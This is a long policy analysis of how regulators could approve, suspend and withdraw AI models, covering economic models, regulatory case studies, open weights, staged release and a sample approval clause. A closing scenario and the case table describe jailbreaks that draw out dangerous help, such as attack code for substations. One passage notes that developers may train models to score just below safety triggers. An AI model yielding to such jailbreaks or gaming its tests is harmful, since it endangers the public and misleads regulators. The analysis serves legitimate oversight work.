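The original result assumes that the choice is all or nothing, or that benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. Later economists found exceptions when neither is true, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that real exceptions are probably rare. A yes-or-no decision on an AI model fits the all-or-nothing assumption well.

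The argument for waiting also assumes that evidence arrives whether or not the government goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give drilling for oil off California as an exception, because nobody can be sure how much oil there is without sinking a well. If only development produces the evidence, the case for some development becomes stronger. They thought most environmental questions could be answered without development, since biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. AI models raise both kinds of question. Testers can check before release whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but they may not foresee what millions of users will try.

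### Approval as a decision to stop testing

For a regulator, waiting usually means asking for more tests. Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled approval as a decision about when to stop. In his model a product has a fixed but unknown danger, which noisy test results gradually reveal. Approving it brings the agency a political benefit, which is larger when many organised patients want the product, and costs it reputation in proportion to the danger. The agency should approve once

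estimated danger ≤ δA − w

where A is the benefit of approval, δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future, and w is the value of waiting for more evidence. As evidence accumulates, w shrinks towards zero. An agency should therefore hold back a product that looks slightly better than break-even if it has seen only a few tests.

In this model, firms that have submitted many products get quicker approvals because the agency starts out less uncertain about them. Familiarity can outweigh a somewhat poor safety record. By the same logic, a large AI developer could get its tenth model approved faster than a start-up's first, even without lobbying.

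Carpenter left recalls out of the model. Agencies can order them, but he argued that by the time they do, the public has concluded that the agency made a bad decision, so approval is "reputationally irreversible". If he is right, a legal power to withdraw approval will speed up approvals less than legislators might hope, because officials will still expect blame for approving a dangerous product. Fear of blame could also make them slow to use the power.

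### Adding withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, built a model that includes withdrawal. A product is either good or bad for society. The firm pays for tests before launch. After launch, use of the product provides evidence at no extra cost, but a bad product harms the public until it is withdrawn. Everyone sees the same evidence, and withdrawal is final.

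The best policy sets three levels of confidence that the product is good. In a hypothetical example, a regulator might abandon testing if its confidence fell to 30%, approve at 90% and withdraw approval at 50%. The withdrawal level always lies between the other two or equals one of them. If confidence is 70% in this example, a new product should stay in testing, but one already on sale should stay on sale because it is still producing evidence and withdrawal would permanently stop that. US drug law as written is stricter, since it requires withdrawal once the evidence no longer meets the standard for approval.

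This reason for leaving a doubtful product on sale is weaker for a hosted AI model, because a suspension can be lifted. A regulator can suspend the model while still more than 50% confident in it, and keep testing it during the suspension.

Emeric Henry and colleagues then ask how to regulate a firm that would launch its product at once and never withdraw it if left alone. If the firm captures all the benefits of a good product, holding it liable for all the harm from a bad one is enough. If a good product also brings large benefits to other people, the firm has too little reason to pay for tests. The regulator should then drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient. If the benefits to others are small, the regulator should keep both standards at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation.

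The power to withdraw approval is a weaker argument for approving AI early than it may appear. A "lenient" standard here means one below the ideal, and it could still be very high for a product that might kill thousands of people. Leniency keeps firms willing to test, but it works only if withdrawal ends the harm. Liability also works only if the firm can pay for the damage, and no developer could pay for a pandemic.

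### A two-period example

Suppose a safe model brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, a dangerous one does harm of 100 in each, and the chance that a model is dangerous is 0.1. If the regulator can't withdraw approval, the expected value of approving is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, so it should refuse.

Now let the regulator withdraw the model after the first period. It detects a dangerous model with probability d, which saves 100, and wrongly withdraws a safe one with probability f, which loses 10. Approval is then worth

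−2 + 10d − 9f

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
| Approve irrevocably | −2 |
| Approve, detect 80% of dangerous models, wrongly withdraw 5% of safe ones | 5.55 |
| Approve, with perfect detection | 8 |
| Wait one period, if testing alone reveals the truth | 9 |
| Wait one period, if testing reveals nothing | 0 |

A good power to withdraw therefore makes it worth approving a model that the regulator should otherwise refuse. But if testing alone would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting is better still, because the regulator gives up one period of benefits and avoids any harm. Early approval is better only when use reveals something that testing cannot. If neither method produces false alarms, use has to catch dangerous models at least 10 percentage points more often than another period of testing would. With four periods left after the first instead of one, 2.5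 points would be enough. However, developers replace AI models quickly, so the evidence from use may be useful for only a short time.

The example leaves out the cost of withdrawal to users who have built on the model. With perfect detection, approval is worthwhile only if that cost is below 80. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) prove more generally that, when a regulator can learn an activity's value only by allowing it, the regulator should block it in advance if its expected value is negative and undoing it would cost more than some threshold. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold, because there is more to learn.

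They also find that firms have an incentive to make an approval too expensive to undo. Their example is Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp's platform with its own, which made a later break-up more expensive. An AI developer could do something similar by integrating its model deeply into hospital or government systems. A regulator that approves early should therefore limit how dependent users become during the first period, for instance by requiring hospitals to keep a working alternative.

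### Harm that a withdrawal cannot undo

Even with perfect detection, the regulator in the example can prevent only the second period's harm, and a dangerous model has already caused a loss of 100 by then. If the first-period loss were 1,000, early approval would be worth −82, and withdrawing approval later could not change that. A power to withdraw is therefore a much better reason to tolerate harms that build up slowly, such as those from bad medical advice, than harms that could happen all at once.

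Some harm also continues after a hosted model goes offline. An attacker who has already used it to break into a power company may have left other ways to get back in. Someone who saved its instructions for making a pathogen still has them. A rival may have trained its own model on the answers, and the FRONTIER Act's clause on derived models would be hard to enforce against a foreign rival. If thieves have copied the weights, they can keep using the model after the developer switches off its servers and paying customers lose access.

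The formula can allow for this by multiplying 10d by the share of later harm that an order prevents. With 80% detection, 5% wrongful withdrawals and a share of 70%, approval is worth 3.15 instead of 5.55. Early approval still makes sense on those figures, but the decision now depends partly on security. A regulator should be more willing to approve a hosted model early if the developer protects the model's weights well and watches for customers who copy its answers in bulk.

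### Released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, d is effectively near zero, because copies survive a withdrawal order even if the regulator discovers the danger the next day. Even with perfect detection, approval would be worth −1 if the order prevented only a tenth of the later harm. The order would have to prevent more than a fifth of that harm for approval to be better than refusal.

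Hospitals would be more likely than criminals to obey the order, so society could also lose much of the benefit while most of the danger remained.

Hosting platforms could still stop casual users by taking down the files, but cloud providers may matter more. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Groups that rent their computers could lose access to them if the provider recognised what they were running. Groups with their own machines could carry on, and there will be more of them as hardware gets cheaper.

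A regulator could also stop the developer from publishing a more capable successor. A repaired version helps only the honest users who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools to trace harmful models and their actions after release, because prevention may fail. Tracing could help police find an attacker, but it would not take the model away from anyone else.

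### The case for a stricter test before release

Because a withdrawal order can do so little later, the regulator needs to be more confident at the start that the model is safe. In the example, irrevocable approval is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 9%. With a perfect power to withdraw, the limit is about 17%. If people would use the model for ten periods instead of two, the limits would be 9% and 50%. These figures are invented, but for any model whose copies stay in use, the gap would widen as the period of use grew longer.

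Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that the results that trigger extra precautions "need to be set more conservatively" for open models. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI's agreement is more persuasive because an AI company has little commercial reason to ask for stricter tests.

Open models should also be tested differently from hosted ones. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken them by accident. A regulator should have testers try to strip the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. A model that passes as a hosted service because its filters work might fail this test as a download.

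#### What open models offer

Supporters of open release may argue that the example undervalues the benefits. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, without sending details of an attack to another company. Researchers can study its internal workings, and hospitals can use it while keeping patient records on site. If these uses doubled the value of a safe model to 20 a period, even irrevocable approval would be worth 16.

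Open weights also protect users from a regulator's mistakes. Allied governments lost access to Mythos in June, but nobody could have taken downloaded copies away from them. However, people could also keep using downloaded copies after a justified withdrawal, which would defeat its purpose.

#### Whether similar models exist anyway

A new release adds little danger if attackers can already download something just as capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the extra risk it adds compared with existing models and other technology. It warns that small increases can add up. A regulator could approve ten models, each barely more dangerous than the last, and end up accepting a total increase in risk that it would have rejected in a single model. The regulator should therefore compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well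 as with the previous release.

The baseline should also include only models that nobody can withdraw. A hosted model with the same abilities is a weak justification for releasing another model's weights, because the hosted model's developer can still switch it off.

The gap between open and closed models is now small. When OpenAI tested practical biological knowledge related to weapons in August 2025, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmarks that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model was about six months behind. For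 hacking, Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap of six to seven months.

These figures weaken the case for a strict test in one country alone, since a foreign developer may soon publish a similar model. The benefit of withdrawing a hosted model is also limited. If open models keep the same pace, taking a dangerous hacking model offline might give defenders about half a year to repair their software before attackers can download an equivalent. That delay is still worthwhile if defenders use it to make the repairs.

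### Staged release

A regulator can allow a limited trial of a model before deciding whether to release it to everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator that chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. They find that this approach works better than taxing the expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes.

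Suppose that only 5% of users get the model in the first period, and that benefits and harms fall in proportion. If the trial reveals the truth, the policy is worth 8.95, compared with 8 for full early approval and 9 for perfect testing. The regulator gets nearly all the information with a twentieth of the exposure. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argued that even when oil development is the only way to get the evidence, a small amount of development may provide most of it.

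Limiting a trial to fewer people may not reduce harm in proportion, because one attacker can do great damage and a trial open to 5% of the public might include that person. Admitting only vetted users reduces the danger, but it also reduces what the regulator learns, because trusted security firms behave differently from criminals. Officials would need to hire testers to act as attackers.

For an open model, the developer could start by keeping the weights and offering a hosted version, first to vetted users and then to the public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered approach, in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates its safety. If the developer gave the weights to a few universities before full release, a single leak would make the release permanent. The regulator should therefore apply its strictest test before the weights leave the developer, even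 if the first recipients are trustworthy.

The lag of open models behind closed ones can also help the regulator. While a closed model is in public use, officials can learn what people do with its abilities before an open model catches up. Waiting produces this evidence without exposing anyone to the open model, as long as developers share their incident reports. By Raschka's estimate, the regulator would have about three months. It would still have to test the open model without safeguards, because a closed model's good record behind strong filters is little evidence about how safe a copy of the open model would be without them.

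## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write a revisable approval

Staged release works only if the regulator can change its mind between stages. Regulators have found that easy in some fields and very hard in others:

| Case | What prompted the action | Who had to prove what | Interim power | Time to the order | Those who relied on the product | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
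| Menaflex | Doubts about the original review | The court did not decide | None used | 24 months from the first press report | The maker went bankrupt | A court victory three years later |
| Avastin for breast cancer | Trials showing a smaller benefit | The FDA, that the evidence fell short | Only for an imminent hazard; not used | 24 months from the results | The drug stayed on sale for other cancers | A new application |
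| Makena | A larger trial showing no benefit | The FDA, that the evidence fell short | Only for an imminent hazard; not used | 49 months from the results | The FDA refused to delay the withdrawal | A new application |
| Patents (inter partes review) | A challenger's petition | The challenger, that a claim was invalid | None | About 18 months from the petition | Owners of older patents can often avoid review | An appeal |
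| DC-10 | A crash, then cracks in other aircraft | The FAA, that the design might break the rules | Immediate suspension | 12 days from the crash | Airlines could appeal quickly | New inspections, after 37 days |
| 737 MAX | A second, similar crash | The FAA, that the crashes might share a cause; then Boeing, that its repair worked | Immediate grounding | 3 days from the second crash | Airlines could fly empty aircraft to storage | New software and training, after 20 months |
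| Cruise | An injury and a disputed account of it | The DMV, that the cars were unsafe | Immediate suspension | 22 days from the accident | Testing with a safety driver continued | Driverless service never returned |
| Waymo on freeways | Cars entering closed lanes | Waymo, that its cars can handle such zones | Immediate restriction | 6 days from the first November incident | City service continued | Evidence, with no published pass mark |
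| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak report | Nobody; the order gave no evidence | Immediate licence requirement | 3 days from release | Customers could use older models | Private commitments, after 18 days |

Agencies that could act before a hearing did so within about three weeks, while the others took 18 months or more. Legal power explains part of this difference, but so does the kind of evidence. The quick orders mostly followed something officials could see, such as a crash, while the slow ones depended on trial statistics or old documents. A jailbreak is more like a crash, because a tester may be able to repeat it in an afternoon.

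The cases also differ in who benefited from delay. The makers of Avastin and Makena could keep selling their drugs during the dispute, whereas Boeing and Waymo had good reason to produce evidence quickly. Who loses money during the delay may matter as much as who has the burden of proof.

Users did best when the agency removed one use of a product and left its other uses alone. None of these agencies arranged a substitute, but customers of Fable 5 had one because Anthropic had kept its older models running.

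### Approvals that expire

An approval with an end date forces a new review even if nobody has complained.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors for up to 40 years and then renews them for up to 20 years at a time. In July 2026 it proposed doubling the renewal term to 40 years, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal would also remove the expiry date from early site permits, which settle most questions about a location before a company applies to build there. The NRC argued that the need to renew a site permit does not depend on whether the site has changed.

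Under the proposal, a company could keep a site permit indefinitely but could rely on its earthquake, weather and population data for only 20 years without an update. The same idea would be useful for AI, with shorter time limits because evidence about an AI model goes out of date much faster. An approval might last two years, while the results of the model's hacking tests counted for only six months.

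Renewal takes time and staff. The NRC's recent reviews for the Hatch and Robinson power plants took up to 12 months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). A review that long would be useless for a model its developer expects to replace within a year. A fixed term can also weaken an agency's claim that it may act before the term ends, so the law should explicitly allow the agency to do so.

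### A burden of proof that stays with the holder

Under US pesticide law, the burden of proof always stays with the company. A company needs an EPA registration to sell a pesticide, and must be able to show at any time that the product does not pose an unreasonable risk, given its benefits.

Even so, the EPA was slow to act on DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. The agency had seen signs of thyroid effects in rats, and in 2013 it ordered the only manufacturer, AMVAC, to carry out several studies, including one on the effects on developing animals. The EPA did not move to suspend a DCPA product over the missing data until April 2022. AMVAC delivered the full study on developing animals that August, according to the EPA's order in the Federal Register (2024).

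The study found that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses. The mothers showed no thyroid harm at ten times that dose. The EPA estimated that some workers who handled DCPA were receiving up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram. In humans, such hormone changes before birth can permanently impair a child's brain development and motor skills. A doctor would be unlikely to connect that impairment with a pesticide.

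The EPA issued its exposure estimates in May 2023 and discussed limits on DCPA with AMVAC for the next 11 months. AMVAC cancelled most of its DCPA products and stopped selling the last one in April 2024, but growers still had stocks and the EPA could not enforce a voluntary halt. On 6 August the agency suspended every DCPA registration immediately, the first such emergency action in almost 40 years, according to the EPA (2024).

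A continuing burden of proof therefore needs a penalty when evidence is missing. If DCPA's registration had lapsed when the study was a year late, AMVAC would have had a strong reason to finish it. An AI regulator could stop a developer from accepting new customers whenever a required test is overdue.

The main drawback is uncertainty for developers, who would have to keep paying for tests as methods improved. They cannot prove that a model has no jailbreaks, so the law should require them to pass specified tests, which is at least possible.

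#### When an emergency order is justified

Under pesticide law, urgency also depends on how long a hearing would take. The EPA assumed that a hearing on cancelling DCPA's registration would take at least 18 months. It can suspend a pesticide if serious harm is likely before that hearing ends. A hearing on the suspension may take another three or four months, and the EPA can issue an emergency order without waiting for it if the risks during those months would probably outweigh the benefits. The EPA must then begin cancellation within 90 days, or the order expires. The company can challenge the order in court immediately.

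This would give an AI regulator a clearer test than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk. It would also narrow the agency's emergency power as hearings became faster, because there would be less time for harm to occur before a hearing.

### Revocation on any fact that would have justified refusal

Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may revoke a licence because of conditions that "would warrant the Commission to refuse to grant a license" if the operator were applying for the first time. The NRC does not have to show that it made a mistake or that the operator broke a rule, but it must still give the operator the notice and chance to comply that the APA requires. In the earlier example of an approved model that proves able to help with a nerve agent, this wording would avoid most of the argument about the agency's power.

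The wording is unclear about whether the NRC should apply the rules from the date of the licence or today's rules. The next section of the Act makes every licence subject to later changes in the law and regulations, which supports applying today's rules. An AI law should state which rules apply.

When a regulator can raise the standard after approval, the holder can never be sure that a plant or model that met the old standard will satisfy the next one. In US nuclear regulation, the backfit rule limits this problem. It covers changes that new requirements force on a plant the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already approved. In the 1980s, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the NRC needed a clearer definition of such changes and more review by senior officials.

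The current rule, eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, generally requires the NRC to show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the improvement justifies the cost. The NRC can skip this test if the change is necessary for adequate protection or to make the plant comply with its licence. In an emergency, it can act first and document its reasons later. If several repairs would work, the operator can usually choose among them.

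According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit had rejected an earlier version that year because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs. The two kinds of requirement can apply to similar equipment. The NRC's published list of orders shows that it required reliable containment vents in 2012 as a matter of adequate protection. The following year, it used the cost test to justify requiring vents that could also withstand a severe accident.

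An AI regulator could apply the same distinction. A developer whose model helped novices make weapons could not object that a fix was expensive. But before requiring a filter that slightly reduced ordinary fraud, the regulator would have to weigh the benefit against the expense and the harmless requests the filter would block. Developers would still argue about what counts as adequate protection, so the approval should define it in terms of test results.

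### Changes agreed in advance

Developers update AI models often, and requiring a full review of every small repair would discourage repairs. The FDA has a similar problem with AI medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged.

The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting another application. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests needs a new application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance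 On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

The developer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, used such a plan to update the software. The new version had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to perform no worse than the old version for specific groups of patients, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

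These plans work best for narrow products. The FDA wants each plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that manufacturers of innovative AI often cannot predict what they will need to change. Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use the plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes to high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

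For a general-purpose model, a plan could cover new filters and software repairs. New training should need separate consent because it may add dangerous abilities. The plan could also set out responses to bad results, such as requiring the developer to return to the previous version if the current one failed a monthly safety test.

#### What recalls of AI devices show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some more than once. Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after approval.

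Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. But by their figures, 43% of the recall events came before a one-year clearance would have lapsed, so even with expiry dates, regulators need the power to act at any time.

The evidence on testing before approval is mixed. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were nearly three times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after they allowed for other differences, the estimated effect of missing study information was smaller, and they could not rule out that it had no effect.

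Both studies are a rough guide to AI models, because many of the devices combine software with hardware such as scanners. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12% of these combined devices and 2% of standalone software. The lower figure may partly reflect poor detection. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual decline in accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event in the FDA's database. Problems with how people used a device were also common among the recalled products, and tests before approval may miss these problems.

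### Published triggers and graded restrictions

An approval can specify in advance which test result or incident will lead to which restriction. ARI proposes that developers' safety frameworks state what model behaviour or test results would require them to stop developing or deploying a model. If the regulator and developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute.

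With written triggers, developers know what to expect, and officials find it harder to invent a standard after the event. But a developer may train the model to score just below a trigger, and secret test questions only partly prevent this.

No list will cover every danger, so the regulator also needs an emergency power. ARI would let an emergency order take effect immediately but end it after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would remain in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit that ARI does not specify. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits are much stricter than those in the FRONTIER Act, under which a provisional order can last 45 days without ordinary court review.

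### Help for users who depend on the model

The approval can require the developer to keep a register of hospitals, utilities and other critical users, tell them about any order the same day, and keep an earlier approved version running. Customers should practise switching to that version, because a hospital may otherwise discover during an emergency that its records software does not work with it.

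Nuclear law has a stronger provision for keeping a service running. If the NRC revokes a plant's licence but the public still needs the plant, it can order the plant taken over and operated, with compensation for its use. An AI regulator is unlikely to run a model itself, but it could let the developer keep serving a few critical users under supervision.

Growers who used DCPA had no transition period. The EPA banned them from using their existing stocks and allowed them only to return the product to AMVAC. The agency had examined their alternatives crop by crop. Growers who transplanted broccoli had adequate substitutes, while those who grew kale or bok choy could face significant extra costs. An AI regulator should examine users' alternatives before an emergency, when it has time to help those with no good alternative.

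Keeping an older model ready uses computing power, and the older model may have the same fault. Any users given extra time should present less risk than the public, for example because the developer has verified every employee with access.

### Protection against pretext

A hostile official could use almost any jailbreak as an excuse to punish a developer. The best protection is to base the order on evidence that people outside the agency can check. In the DCPA order, the EPA published the doses, the estimated exposures and its objections to AMVAC's proposals. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no comparable detail for the company to answer.

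ARI would reserve emergency powers for senior officials in named offices, who would have to consult technical advisers. The head of the testing office could also sign a statement of the results, so that the official who issued the order could not quietly alter them. Testing comparable models and letting a court immediately hear claims of bad faith would also help.

These protections take time, and publishing too much could help attackers. In an emergency, the agency may have to issue the order before it compares other models, and show the most dangerous evidence only to the developer and the judge.

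### A sample approval clause

Congress would have to authorise a clause like this one, because an agency cannot give itself a power that the law does not grant. Congress would also have to set the court deadlines. The numbers are illustrative.

1. This approval covers version 1 of the model, running on servers that the developer controls, for 12 months. Releasing the weights needs separate approval. If the developer applies for renewal on time, this approval continues for up to 60 days after its end date while the Agency decides.
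2. The developer must pass the safety tests in Annex A every three months. If the results are more than 14 days late, it may not accept new customers until it delivers them.
3. The Agency may modify, suspend or revoke this approval because of any fact that would justify refusing the same application today. It does not have to show an earlier mistake or a broken rule. If the model passes Annex A, the Agency may require more safeguards only if their benefits justify their costs.
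4. The developer may add filters and repair software faults under the test plan in Annex B. Retraining the model or giving it new tools needs the Agency's consent.
5. The Agency must test credible reports of jailbreaks within five days. If it reproduces one that gives dangerous help unavailable from any freely downloadable model, the developer must limit access to verified critical users within 24 hours. If this fails, or someone uses the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the developer must switch the model off. It has 30 days to repair lesser jailbreaks.
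6. The Agency may enforce paragraph 5 before a hearing if the risks of waiting outweigh the benefits. It must give the developer its evidence with the order and hold a hearing within 10 days. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the Agency asks a court to extend it, and after 14 days unless the court has done so. By day 60 the Agency must lift the order or begin revocation, during which the court may keep the restriction in force.
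7. The order must describe the fault and state which test will end the restriction, the pass mark and who will run the test.
8. The developer must keep an earlier approved version available and tell customers about an order the same day. If it has to switch the model off, critical users may keep access for 30 days unless the Agency explains in writing why that would be too dangerous.
9. The Agency must publish its reasons within three days, without details that would help an attacker, and run the same test on comparable models within 14 days. It may not base an order on the developer's political views or criticism of the government. The developer may take a claim of bad faith to court at once.

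### A jailbreak four months after approval

Suppose the Agency approves a hosted model on 1 March and 20 million people start using it. On 1 July, a university team reports a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on the equipment that controls electricity substations.

#### Day 1

The Agency's testers get working code in 14 of 20 jailbreak attempts. The best downloadable model never produces working code. Paragraph 5 therefore requires the developer to limit access, and the Agency must decide whether it can act before the hearing.

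Suppose officials estimate a one-in-500 chance that someone will use the jailbreak within 10 days to cause a $5 billion blackout. The expected loss is $10 million. If moving to the older version costs the average user 10 cents over those 10 days, the restriction costs about $2 million and is easy to justify. If there were no older version and each user lost $1, the restriction would cost $20 million, twice the expected loss. A good fallback therefore reduces users' losses and makes the restriction easier for the regulator to justify.

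The Agency sends the developer its order and evidence, and the developer moves most users to the older version that evening. Testers have tried the jailbreak on that version 20 times without success, and they keep trying. The failures so far are weak evidence that the older version resists the jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time.

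#### Day 10

The Agency publishes its reasons and goes to court on day 3. Before the hearing on day 10, the developer adds a filter under Annex B. Testers make 300 varied attempts to get past it, and nine succeed. The order requires 3,000 attempts with no successes, so the restriction remains.

The developer argues that a competitor's hosted model can write the same code. The testers confirm this, and the competitor receives an order too. The argument fails because paragraph 5 makes an exception only for help available from models that anyone can download. On day 12 the court extends the order after an independent expert repeats the test.

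#### Day 60

With the Agency's consent, the developer has retrained the model to refuse the dangerous requests. Testers make 3,000 new attempts, and all of them fail. The model also passes Annex A again. The Agency lifts the order and restores public access to the model.

If the model had failed, the Agency would have begun revocation under paragraph 3 without having to argue whether its testers should have found the jailbreak in March. The developer would still have had a hearing, and critical users could have kept their restricted access only if the court extended the order on those terms.

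#### Where the clause could fail

The Agency might miss the five-day deadline for testing a report if it had too few testers. Even if it acted on time, anyone who had saved working attack code before 1 July would still have it. A criminal might also steal a verified employee's account, and the 3,000 attempts might miss a technique that the testers had not thought of.

The comparison with downloadable models could become a problem within months. If a downloadable model could write the same code by January, an identical jailbreak would count as less serious under paragraph 5, even though the substations might be no safer. Restricting one hosted model would then achieve little, so the Agency would need to help electricity companies repair their equipment.

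A hostile official could also follow every paragraph and still treat a developer unfairly by searching its models for faults more thoroughly than anyone else's. Running the same test on competitors' models shows whether they share a known fault, but not whether they have faults that the Agency never looked for.
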